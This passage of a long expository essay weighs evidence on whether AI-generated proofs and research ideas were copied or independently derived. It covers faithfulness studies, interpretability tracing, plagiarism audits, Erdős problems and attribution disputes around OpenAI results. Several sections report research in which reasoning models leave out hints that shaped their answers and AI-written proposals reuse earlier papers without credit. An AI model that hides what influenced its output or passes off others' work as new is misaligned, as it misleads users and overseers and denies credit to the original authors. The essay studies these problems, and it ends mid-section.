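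The percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A different method of judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. Young found no strong relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints.

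Training a model to reason at length seems to help it report what influenced it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Young cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This may be the most relevant result for a proof, because a paper that contains a correct argument is a helpful hint.

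If the model's reasoning never mentions a source, the mathematician can use these rates to estimate the probability of copying. Suppose that probability was 50% beforehand, and that a model never mentions a source it didn't use. If models mention 70% of the sources they use, the lack of a mention lowers the probability to 23%. If they mention 25%, it falls to 43%, and if they mention 2%, it hardly changes.

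A model's final answer is even less likely than its reasoning to mention where an idea came from. A keyword count in Young's study found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question normally leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a reader who has only the finished proof will miss many of the acknowledgments in the reasoning.

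*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem in ordinary test questions without planted hints. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supporting it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length generally did better, but their reasoning still didn't always show how they had reached the answer.

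### Recall and computation inside a model

Researchers can also try to trace a model's internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it added "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

To find out, they built a substitute for part of the model, using 30 million features in place of its neurons, which are harder to interpret. They used it to graph which features had contributed to the word "Austin", and these included features for Texas. They then checked the graph by changing activity inside the original model. Weakening the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

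Changing the intermediate step changed the answer in the expected way, which is strong evidence that the model took that step. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that contributed to the answer at the same time, so one word can come partly from recall and partly from computation.

Computation also depends on recall. The model had to recall that Dallas is in Texas before it could use that fact. When it adds numbers, it uses features that work like entries in a table, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and it uses the same entry in different contexts. A trace of the mathematician's proof could likewise show the model computing with remainders at every step, even if it had learned from the 1987 paper to try remainders.

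Tracing a whole proof would be much harder than tracing "Austin". Each graph explains one token, and a two-page proof has a thousand or more, plus any reasoning that came before it. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, researchers would understand two or three of a proof's ten most important steps, and the rate for research mathematics is probably lower. The substitute also reproduces the model's activity imperfectly and does not explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to.

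Even a complete trace would not identify the source, because features represent concepts rather than documents. A feature for taking remainders could have formed from the 1987 paper, the 1960s textbook or thousands of ordinary exercises. Linking the feature to one of these sources would require a method such as influence functions or retraining.

### What a reasoning log can show

A full log is most reliable as a record of what the model was exposed to during the conversation. It can show that the model opened the 1987 paper, or that the user suggested remainders before the model did. If the log is complete and shows neither, the mathematician can rule out both routes, but not exposure in training.

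False starts are weaker evidence, but they favor derivation. Suppose the log shows the model trying remainders after division by five, finding a network where the argument fails, and using that failure to figure out why seven would work. A model reciting the paper would not need these steps. Leibniz's wrong rule is the same kind of evidence.

However, a model could also remember that remainders are useful for this problem and work out the rest. Suppose a model would leave such a log 60% of the time if it derived the whole argument, 5% of the time if it recited the paper, and 40% of the time if it was guided by a memory it didn't mention. The log would then be 12 times as likely if the model derived the argument as if it recited the paper, but only 1.5 times as likely as if it was guided by memory.

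People's searches can be guided in this way too. In an experiment in *Reconsidering unconscious persistence*, 30 people studied pairs of words and later solved word puzzles. Some of the solutions were words they had studied, but only six people noticed this. The other 24 solved fewer of those puzzles when they had practised keeping the solution word out of mind, so the earlier session affected their performance without their knowledge. They had little chance to notice, since people solved on average only about ten such puzzles out of 60.

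Lindsey and colleagues found something similar inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Changing those features changed the ending. The researchers found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined. Someone reading the second line could not tell that the model had selected the rhyme in advance. Similarly, a log may appear to show a model discovering the remainder trick through a search when the model was heading toward it from the start.

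The length of a reasoning log does not help show whether it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that left out an influential hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, while Young found no consistent relationship between length and acknowledgment across the 12 models.

A better approach is to test whether the steps in the log affected what came next. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer changed varied considerably from task to task. If the mathematician can edit the model's reasoning and run it again, she could remove the failed attempt with five or change its result. If the model still goes straight to seven, the failed attempt probably did not lead it to seven. If the model takes a different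 route, the attempt mattered, although the decision to try remainders may still have come from the paper.

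## Expert audits of AI-generated ideas and proofs

The mathematician knows about the 1987 paper only because a colleague came across it. In an expert audit, specialists read an AI's finished work and deliberately search for earlier versions of its ideas. Unlike a search for matching words, a specialist can recognize an argument in unfamiliar notation, but only if they know the earlier work or find it.

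### Looking for the sources of research proposals

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 researchers to assume that AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to search for the originals. Of the 50 documents they examined, 36 were new proposals in the researchers' stated specialties, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using Si, Yang and Hashimoto's program for generating research ideas. The other 14 were examples that developers had published to showcase their systems, four from Si and colleagues and ten from the AI Scientist, a program that writes whole papers.

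| Score | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step for step | 9 |
| 4 | Much of the method combines two or three earlier works | 9 |
| 3 | The method is fairly similar to earlier ones, with no exact match | 16 |
| 2 | The resemblance is very slight | 14 |
| 1 | The proposal is completely new | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi counted a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to check. Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including six more cases whose source authors did not respond or could not be reached raises the figure to 36%.

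The clearest case is a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers, one of the four examples published by Si and colleagues. It follows a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun step for step, and its "resonance graph" corresponds to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". Si and colleagues' own reviewers, who on average rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones, had not noticed the match.

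High novelty ratings are weak evidence that an idea has no source, because reviewers asked how new an idea seems mostly compare it with whatever comes to mind, while those asked to find its source search for one. But telling people to presume plagiarism also makes them find too much of it. Gupta and Pruthi's figures imply that the experts first gave 24 documents a 4 or 5, and that the source authors reviewed 18 of these and lowered six to a 3 or a 2. They rejected a third of the accusations they reviewed, even though they had some reason to agree that an AI had borrowed from them.

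The study has no human comparison group, which makes the 24% hard to interpret. If the same experts, with the same instructions, had found close sources for 20% of human proposals, the AI figure would be unremarkable. If they had found them for 5%, the AI proposals would look much more derivative. The sample of 50 documents is also small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. Even a human group would not show how often ideas match by independent convergence, because researchers read the same papers and sometimes borrow from them without realizing it.

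A score of 5 also measures resemblance rather than origin. The program begins by searching an academic database and giving Claude the papers it finds, so it is easy to learn more by checking whether the source of a proposal was among them. If it was, Claude had the source in its working text when it wrote the proposal. If not, training would be the more likely route.

### Automatic detectors

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers as proposals that looked new, then asked two models to detect the copying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognized the copy about 89% of the time when given both the proposal and its source. When they had to find the source in an academic database first, Claude's rate fell to 51% and GPT-4o's to 69%. When they had to rely only on what they had learned in training, Claude's rate was 1% and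 GPT-4o's was 33%. GPT-4o may have scored higher because it had written the copies.

If a model recognizes 89% of copies once it has the source, these rates suggest that the search found the right paper about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. Finding the source is therefore harder than recognizing the copy. OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

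Each proposal in this test was a deliberate copy of a single paper, which should make detection easier than in real cases. Because no proposal was original, the test can't measure how often the detectors would mistake an original proposal for a copy, and a program that always answered "copied" would have scored 100%.

### Erdős problems that somebody had already solved

Mathematicians have carried out similar audits on the many problems that Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom collects these problems on a website that lists each as open or solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive posted that the company's model had solved ten of the open problems. Within days, Bloom pointed out that the model had found solutions already published by others, and the executive deleted the post.

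*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes such work more accurately, as finding published solutions to ten problems and published partial progress on ten others. At the end of that month, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Some had that label only because nobody had connected them with the papers that solved them, so it was a mistake to treat the label as proof that a solution was new. Finding these papers is still useful in itself.

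Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took more care in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They gave 700 of the open problems to Aletheia, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini. Software filtered the answers, and human experts then checked the promising ones for errors and for earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues consider 13 of the problems addressed. The sections of their paper list four seemingly new solutions (two of which solve only part of a problem), four independent rediscoveries and five solutions that Aletheia found in the literature. The abstract instead lists five problems as newly solved and eight as already solved.

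For the rediscoveries, Aletheia produced a correct argument and people later found an earlier one.

| Problem | Earlier version | Evidence about exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 397 | A 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team | Aletheia's log shows no direct copying from it |
| 659 | A 2014 blog post with most of the argument | Aletheia did not open the post |
| 935 | A comment from November 2025 on the page of another Erdős problem | Aletheia did not open the page, and the comment is later than the base model's training data |
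| 1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | Aletheia did not open the paper, but its log often mentions the sequel |

None of these sources was an obvious place to look. On the forum that preserves the Olympiad question, one person had called the question "too easy". The people who wrote the 1981 remark seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős. The match for problem 935 came to light only because Wouter van Doorn, who had written the comment, read Feng and colleagues' paper within a week of its release and recognized his own construction. Feng and colleagues then changed the result's classification from new to rediscovered.

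Problem 935 is also the best evidence of independent convergence among the four, because the dates rule out the comment having been in the base model's training data. A later stage of training could have included it, but that explanation is hardly needed. Feng and colleagues call the argument well known to experts and about as hard as a graduate exercise. Both versions start from a standard fact about the Pell equation, an old topic in number theory, so a common source and a short derivation would be enough to explain the similarity.

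Feng and colleagues think "subconscious" plagiarism by the AI is very likely for problem 1089, which concerns how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances. "Very likely" seems too strong. Aletheia openly took an upper bound from the 1983 sequel and added its own lower bound, using strings of zeros and ones that all contain the same number of ones. In high dimensions, the two bounds agree closely enough to give the answer. Someone who had read only the sequel could have taken that last step, so the repeated mentions of the sequel explain the result about as well as a hidden memory of the 1981 remark does.

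Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the logs do not show what the model learned in training, but a wrong citation can give a clue. For problem 652, Aletheia relied on a theorem from "Pach–Sharir 1992", which Feng and colleagues could not find. A 1998 paper by Pach and Sharir has a similar theorem with different exponents, so Aletheia had probably recalled the theorem imperfectly. GPT-5.2 Pro solved the same problem using a newer theorem by somebody else, so the two systems were at least not both repeating the same finished proof.

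Half of the eight results that Aletheia did not simply locate in the literature turned out to have an earlier solution. That share is far higher than the 2–3% of ordinary research projects in which someone else gets the result first, but these problems had been public for decades, and those an AI could solve in early 2026 were probably among the easiest. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

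A failed search for an earlier solution is better evidence that a result is new when the searcher is good at finding such solutions. Erdős problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognized as solved autonomously by an AI system, with no earlier solution known. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that KoishiChan, a user of Bloom's site, had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, but did not find one this time. Suppose there was a 50% chance before the search that an earlier solution existed, and that KoishiChan finds 80% of such solutions. After the failed search, the chance falls to about 17%. If KoishiChan finds only 30%, it falls to about 41%. Even if the solution is new, it may not be deep. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and says that it was solved with known methods.

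### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten much harder problems. An internal version of its Astra model had found the arguments, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a version of each proof for the proof checker Lean. A Lean check shows that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each result, which is weaker evidence than a full log because it was written for readers.

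One result improves the upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Mathematicians can prove such limits by constructing functions with certain properties, known as Cohn–Elkies functions. OpenAI's paper applied the Mellin transform to these functions and presented this as its first new idea. The transform describes a function by how it behaves when its input is stretched or shrunk. In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University points out that this step already features prominently in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, which OpenAI did not cite. He concludes that OpenAI must have trained its models on that paper.

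Miller is probably right that the model was trained on the paper, since it had been freely available online for ten years, but so had many other papers on the subject. The Mellin transform is a standard tool, and it is natural to try here because the functions in this problem can be taken to depend only on distance. If one in three people working independently would have tried it, the match multiplies the odds of copying by at most 3.

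Another of the ten results concerns groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate every finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a non-sofic group. Astra's proof establishes that one exists.

The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Gábor Kun works, explained what the proof took from earlier papers. In 2016 Kun showed that, for certain groups, the finite networks that imitate the group split into highly connected pieces called expanders. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom showed what follows if there is only one such piece. Astra's argument adds a way to match the separate pieces to obtain a single expander, so the 2019 theorem applies. A carefully chosen group then leads to a contradiction. On the website MathOverflow,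 Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the original announcement said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". That may be literally defensible for sofic groups, since nobody had found a group that wasn't sofic. But it gives a false impression of the field, because Kun and Thom had recently proved the two theorems that the new proof needed most. OpenAI later changed the announcement to describe each result as resolving or making substantial progress on a long-standing problem.

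OpenAI told Scientific American that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. It also promised "small updates" to the paper. Weisstein's bibliography on the reference site MathWorld dates the revision to 6 August. In its announcement, OpenAI argued that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, but this was a reason for people not to claim authorship of an AI's proof and did not address whether the proof credits earlier mathematicians.

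### Missing citations, copying and overstated novelty

Miller called the omission plagiarism and research misconduct, and said OpenAI was deliberately running over other people's work. These accusations combine several charges that need different evidence.

| Charge | What would settle it | Ball packing | Non-sofic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citation | The new paper and the earlier one | The paper did not cite Miller's | The paper names both main sources |
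| Copying | Training records, full logs or retraining | Plausible but unproven | Open use of published theorems |
| Overstated novelty | The claim and the earlier literature | The paper presented a published step as new | The announcement implied a decade without progress |

The missing citation is a fault even if Astra worked out the step alone, because the people who prepared the paper could have looked for earlier uses of the step. The omission does not show that they left out the reference deliberately. They may not have known about the 2016 paper, and when a model supplies an idea without its source, users have no hint that there is something to look up.

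Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, makes a similar distinction about the non-sofic group. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, and he blamed the exaggeration on the company's publicity. The proof depends on Kun and Thom's work, but it uses their theorems openly, as any mathematician might.

Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing the expander matching problem with ChatGPT before the announcement. The published papers don't supply this part of the proof. Thom later asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered its training data and whether the model could access them while working on the proof. Mark Sellke, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in one line that "that did not happen".

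Thom thinks this answered only the question about direct access. In the separate dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data derived from users' activity had helped improve its models. Thom had switched off training on his chats on 29 June, but he cannot tell from that setting what happened to earlier ones, and he does not claim to have proof.

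Thom was also surprised that Astra took his and Kun's route, since most researchers preferred methods based on quantum games. Astra's choice is good evidence that it drew on their work, which nobody disputes, but poor evidence that it drew on the chats, because the published papers would have led it the same way. Telling these sources apart would require a detail that was in the chats but not in the papers, such as an unusual definition or an unnecessary condition in the matching step. If Thom kept his chats, he could look for such a detail without OpenAI's help. OpenAI could also check its training records.

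### Known ideas in a new combination

Fournier-Facio found the result less novel after reading it closely, because it combined ideas from the literature. On Gupta and Pruthi's scale, a method that combines two or three earlier works without credit gets a 4 and counts as plagiarism. The non-sofic proof might have received a 4 if it had left out its references, even though it settled a famous question. The scale measures how much of a method came from elsewhere, not how hard it was to combine the parts.

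Both theorems had been public since 2019, and their authors were trying to extend them, yet nobody had combined the two theorems in this way. The seven-year gap suggests that the matching step was not obvious, though the gap would be stronger evidence if more people had been trying. Merton's complaint about historical lists also applies, since nobody knows how many able mathematicians attempted this route and failed.

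Experts' follow-up work is also informative. Weisstein's bibliography lists a paper by Kun and Thom on further non-sofic groups in August 2026, and another by Thom and a co-author in October. Specialists had gone years without an example, so if they could extend the subject within weeks of the proof, Astra had probably given them something they lacked. By contrast, the proposal about model uncertainty renamed the parts of one paper and kept its method.

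Readers can struggle to tell which part of an AI's proof is new. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen discusses another of the ten results. He complains that the paper covers routine preparation at length and then introduces the crucial step, a way of aligning quantum states, with little emphasis. He asks experts to say if the calculations look familiar. An auditor who doesn't know which step matters may spend most of the time tracing the standard parts, which have many earlier sources.

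### Sources that auditors miss

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 more mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) quotes mathematicians advising the company who called this "the beginning, not the completion". A day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected that OpenAI had ignored the norms of research and that publishing so many files at once was a display of power rather than scholarship. The AHM's statement does not name an earlier source that a manuscript failed to credit, so its complaint is of a different kind from Miller's.

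One day would have been too short to reach such a finding anyway. If a specialist needed two working days to trace the ideas in one manuscript, all 722 would take one person about six and a half years. Specialists will naturally start with the famous problems. A missing source for an obscure problem may go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the only person who would recognize it has left mathematics.

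Audits also tend to overcount new results, because no search can prove that an earlier version doesn't exist. A later discovery can show that a result counted as new was already known, as van Doorn's did. The count of four seemingly new results in Feng and colleagues' study is therefore an upper limit.

If auditors work separately, they could use the overlap in their findings to estimate how much they miss. Suppose two specialists examine the same 100 proofs. One finds earlier sources for 20 and the other for 15, and ten proofs are on both lists. The second specialist found half of the first one's cases, so probably found about half of all the cases that exist. That implies a total of about 30, of which the two together have found 25. But specialists in one field tend to know the same papers, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of missed sources is too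 low. If both had trained after 1990 and neither had heard of the 1987 paper, their agreement that the remainder trick was new would be little stronger as evidence than one specialist's opinion.

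## Case reports: the same finding reached twice

Stephen Miller could compare OpenAI's ball-packing proof with a paper that had been online for ten years. By contrast, in four cases from 2025 and 2026, nobody had published the matching work when an AI system produced its version, so no literature search would have found it. If the AI copied that work, it must have had private access to it, for example through a file or a chat.

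### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies how bacteria pass genes to one another. His team worked on small pieces of DNA that build their own protein shell but need a tail from a virus to enter a new cell. A virus that infects bacteria usually attacks only a few kinds of them, yet the same pieces of DNA turn up in many species. After years of experiments, the team found that the pieces can use tails from many different viruses, and that each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria.

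Before publishing this, Penadés asked the same question of AI co-scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* (BBC News, 2025) reports that the system returned five hypotheses, with the team's own answer at the top. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

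The idea more likely reached the system through the prompt. New Scientist reported in *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) that Penadés's team had published a 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and that the system had been given this paper. At the time, the team thought the tails came only from viruses infecting the same cell. It later learned that the DNA could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés told New Scientist that everything the system needed had already been published, but in separate pieces.

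The matching idea was therefore one step beyond a paper the system had available. If a biologist who had just read that paper would rank the right answer first one time in three, the match multiplies the odds of a leak by at most 3. A leak that seemed to have a 0.1% chance beforehand would still have only about a 0.3% chance. Penadés also knew the answer when he wrote the question. Asking why the same DNA appears in so many species directs attention to the tail, because the tail determines which species the DNA can enter.

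Google could easily test this by running the system again without the 2023 paper, using a question written by a biologist who does not know the answer. The other four hypotheses may be better evidence of the system's ability than the match is. One of them can't have leaked from the team's files because, according to the BBC, it had never occurred to Penadés's team, which then began working on it.

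### Two encryption proofs in one day

In July 2026 Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, heard the same open question at a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Ragavan worked on it alone, and Sahai worked with Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara. Both efforts used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper on July 23 at 10:35 a.m., and Ragavan submitted his three hours and eighteen minutes later, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*.

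The question concerned unclonable encryption. Suppose an interceptor splits an encrypted quantum state between two people, Bob and Charlie, who can no longer communicate. Both then learn the key, and each has to name the encrypted bit, 0 or 1. They can both be right half the time by agreeing in advance to say 0. The aim was to find an efficient scheme that relied on no unproven assumptions and under which they could do hardly any better.

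Both papers build the scheme from Pauli strings, which are lists of letters, one for each quantum bit (qubit). X, Y and Z each stand for a measurement of that qubit, and I means leaving it alone. The product of the measurement results is +1 or −1. The key is a random Pauli string. To send a 0, the sender prepares a random state for which the product is certain to be +1, and to send a 1, a random state for which it is certain to be −1.

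| | Ragavan | Ananth and Sahai |
|---|---|---|
| Keys allowed | Every string except all I's | Strings that begin with X or Y |
| Number of keys for *n* qubits | 4<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 | 2 × 4<sup>*n*−1</sup> |
| Upper limit on Bob and Charlie's success | 1/2 + ½√(2<sup>*n*</sup>/(4<sup>*n*</sup> − 1)) | 1/2 + 1/√(2<sup>*n*+1</sup>) |
| Use of the model | Six rounds of conversation | A UCLA system that has models criticize their own solutions |

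With 20 qubits, the limits are about 50.05% and 50.07%, and they differ only because the numbers of keys differ. The two teams later merged their papers, and Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026), in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*, give one formula that covers both limits. They also show that any set with far more than 2<sup>*n*</sup> keys would work, so the choice between these two sets is nearly arbitrary. Someone working from the other team's draft would probably have kept its set, so the different choices are some evidence that neither team worked from the other's draft.

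The proofs are even more alike than the schemes. If Bob is right with probability *b*, Charlie with probability *c*, and they disagree with probability *d*, then both are right with probability (*b* + *c* − *d*)/2. An interceptor who sends the whole state to one of them at random makes each right three-quarters of the time, but they disagree half the time, so the probability that both are right is only 1/2. A proof has to show that if Bob and Charlie are each right unusually often, they also disagree often.

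Both proofs use the same three steps. First, they represent Bob's and Charlie's advantages over guessing as matrices and show that the product of these matrices is tiny. Next, they insert a filter that gives more weight to cases where the two agree. Finally, they convert the upper bound on the product into an upper bound on the sum of the advantages minus the disagreement. Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, calls the filter a "disagreement conditioner". The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Say New Quantum Encryption Method Can’t Be Copied* describes a "filtered-overlap argument" in Ananth and Sahai's original version.

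According to Ragavan, the two proofs differ substantively only in how they show that the product is tiny. Swapping the order of two Pauli strings either leaves their product unchanged or flips its sign, and Ragavan's proof uses the even balance between these outcomes to cancel most terms. Ananth and Sahai's proof uses the fact that the diagonal entries of the product of two different Pauli strings add up to zero.

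The teams had one private link through Yao-Ting Lin, Ragavan's friend and Ananth's doctoral student. Ragavan sent Lin his proof, but Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Lin could not look at it right away because he was in a meeting with Ananth, where he heard about the other proof. Ananth and Sahai therefore had their result before Lin read Ragavan's, so direct copying is very unlikely.

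They did have an older source in common. Just before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the scheme somewhere. Pierre Botteron, Anne Broadbent and four colleagues had published a similar one on July 8, in *Towards Unconditional Uncloneable Encryption*. Their scheme used only strings that flip a sign when any two swap places, which leaves too few keys for strong security, and they proved it secure only for small cases. Broadbent told Scientific American that the new approach was, in hindsight, an obvious thing to look into.

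Another group got from the older scheme to the new one without GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. In *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi (2026) say that they had the idea of using other sets of Pauli strings in May, two months before the talk. They studied the same set of keys as Ragavan but proved only partial security for it. Earlier AI models helped with some sections, but the idea was their own. Botteron had helped create the older scheme, so the group had a head start, but their work still suggests that the older paper is enough to explain why the two schemes match. The match between the proofs needs some further explanation, and the obvious candidate is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

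The model probably did not recite the proof from its training data, since specialists in this small field considered the problem open. Ragavan's description of the conversation is further evidence that the model derived the proof. In the early rounds, the agents mostly used a standard technique that limited Bob and Charlie's success to some constant above one half. Ragavan then pushed them towards simpler methods, and they found a complete proof in the sixth round.

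### Whether two runs of one model are independent

The merged paper describes the two teams' conversations with the model as "concurrent and independent". This description is accurate if it means that neither team learned anything from the other, but misleading if it is taken to mean that two unrelated solvers found the same proof.

Suppose a problem has five workable proofs. Two unrelated solvers who are equally likely to use any of them will agree 20% of the time. If a model produces one of the proofs in 80% of its runs and each of the others in 5%, two runs will agree 65% of the time, although neither affects the other. If copying always produces a match, then a match multiplies the odds of copying by 5 for the unrelated solvers but by only about 1.5 for two users of that model.

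For the same reason, historians should be wary of counting this case as an ordinary multiple discovery. The Poisson model assumes independent attempts, but both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, so their attempts shared everything it had learned. One could equally count the case as a single discovery that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made at the request of two teams.

The security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used*, is more concerned that checkers who rely on one model may all miss the same mistake, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Ivezic concedes that the July papers are not an example, because both teams agreed on a correct answer, and that a problem with one natural solution would also lead them to the same answer. Ragavan also released a version of the main proof for Lean, whose checker does not depend on any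 language model's judgment.

To find out how much of the agreement came from the model, researchers could give the original question twenty times each to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and another company's model of similar ability. The agreement would come from the model if GPT-5.6 nearly always found the proof with the filter and the other model found different ones, and from the problem if both nearly always found the proof with the filter. The models would need to predate July 23 and have no web access, because the proofs are now online. Different companies' models can reach the same theorem at about the same time. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, in November 2026.

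In a later paper, *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states*, Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026) also credit GPT-5.6 with their discovery. They state in the abstract that their prompts included the papers by Ananth and Sahai and by Ragavan, so in this case the model is known to have been exposed to the earlier proofs.

### Navier–Stokes and the word "forced"

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without friction.

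In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a blowup for the Euler equations under a smooth outside force. They had collaborated privately, with help from several companies' models. About twelve hours later, OpenAI announced a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, also under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster published his account in a public statement, and OpenAI published its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

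| Date (2026) | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | The pair obtain their Euler result | |
| August 28 | | Training of a new internal model is under way |
| September 1 | | Staff hear that two Millennium problems have been solved, and start work |
| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to OpenAI about the rumor | |
| September 5 | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours |
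| September 6 | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Staff contact the pair after checking the proof |
| September 7 | The pair announce their Euler result | |
| September 8 | | OpenAI publishes its proof |

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, but they finished two days before the pair's announcement, so they can't have read it. If they used the pair's work, it must have reached them some other way. Buckmaster's email of September 3 is an unlikely route, because it confirmed that the pair had results to publish but did not contain any mathematics or name the equations.

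Buckmaster suspected a connection as soon as he heard that OpenAI's proof used a force. In his statement, quoted in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he called this "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach. He did not think a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone.

A shared decision to use an outside force is stronger evidence of copying when few people working on the same problem would make it. If one in twenty mathematicians working on blowup would use an outside force, a match between two of them could multiply the odds of copying by up to 20. But the official problem has four versions. Solving version A or B means proving that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, while solving C or D means proving that a flow can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed. OpenAI says it gave A and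 B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. If agents working on C or D would use a force nine times in ten, the match multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

That lower figure depends on OpenAI's account of its prompts. Buckmaster says that in their first call OpenAI told him the model had received only the problem statement, and that he learned only later in the call that a team had worked on the problem and tried several approaches. The published account is close to this later version, describing several rounds of prompting in which staff used Codex to collect useful insights from different groups of agents and passed them on. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. An outside reader with the original prompts could check whether, and when, anyone told the agents to use a force.

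OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* counts against copying because it uses no outside force, which makes it a stronger result than the pair's. If the model had learned from their drafts, the forced version would probably have been easiest for it to produce. The mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in this area, said that the model solved the Euler problem by totally different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. This may exaggerate the difference, since OpenAI's Euler proof, like the pair's, repeats a construction over a series of scales, but so do many other proofs about fluids.

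The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to explain this way, because Scientific American also reports that it followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says it prompted the Navier–Stokes agents with their own Euler solution. If that solution really was so different, the similar method must have come from somewhere else.

### The work both sides built on

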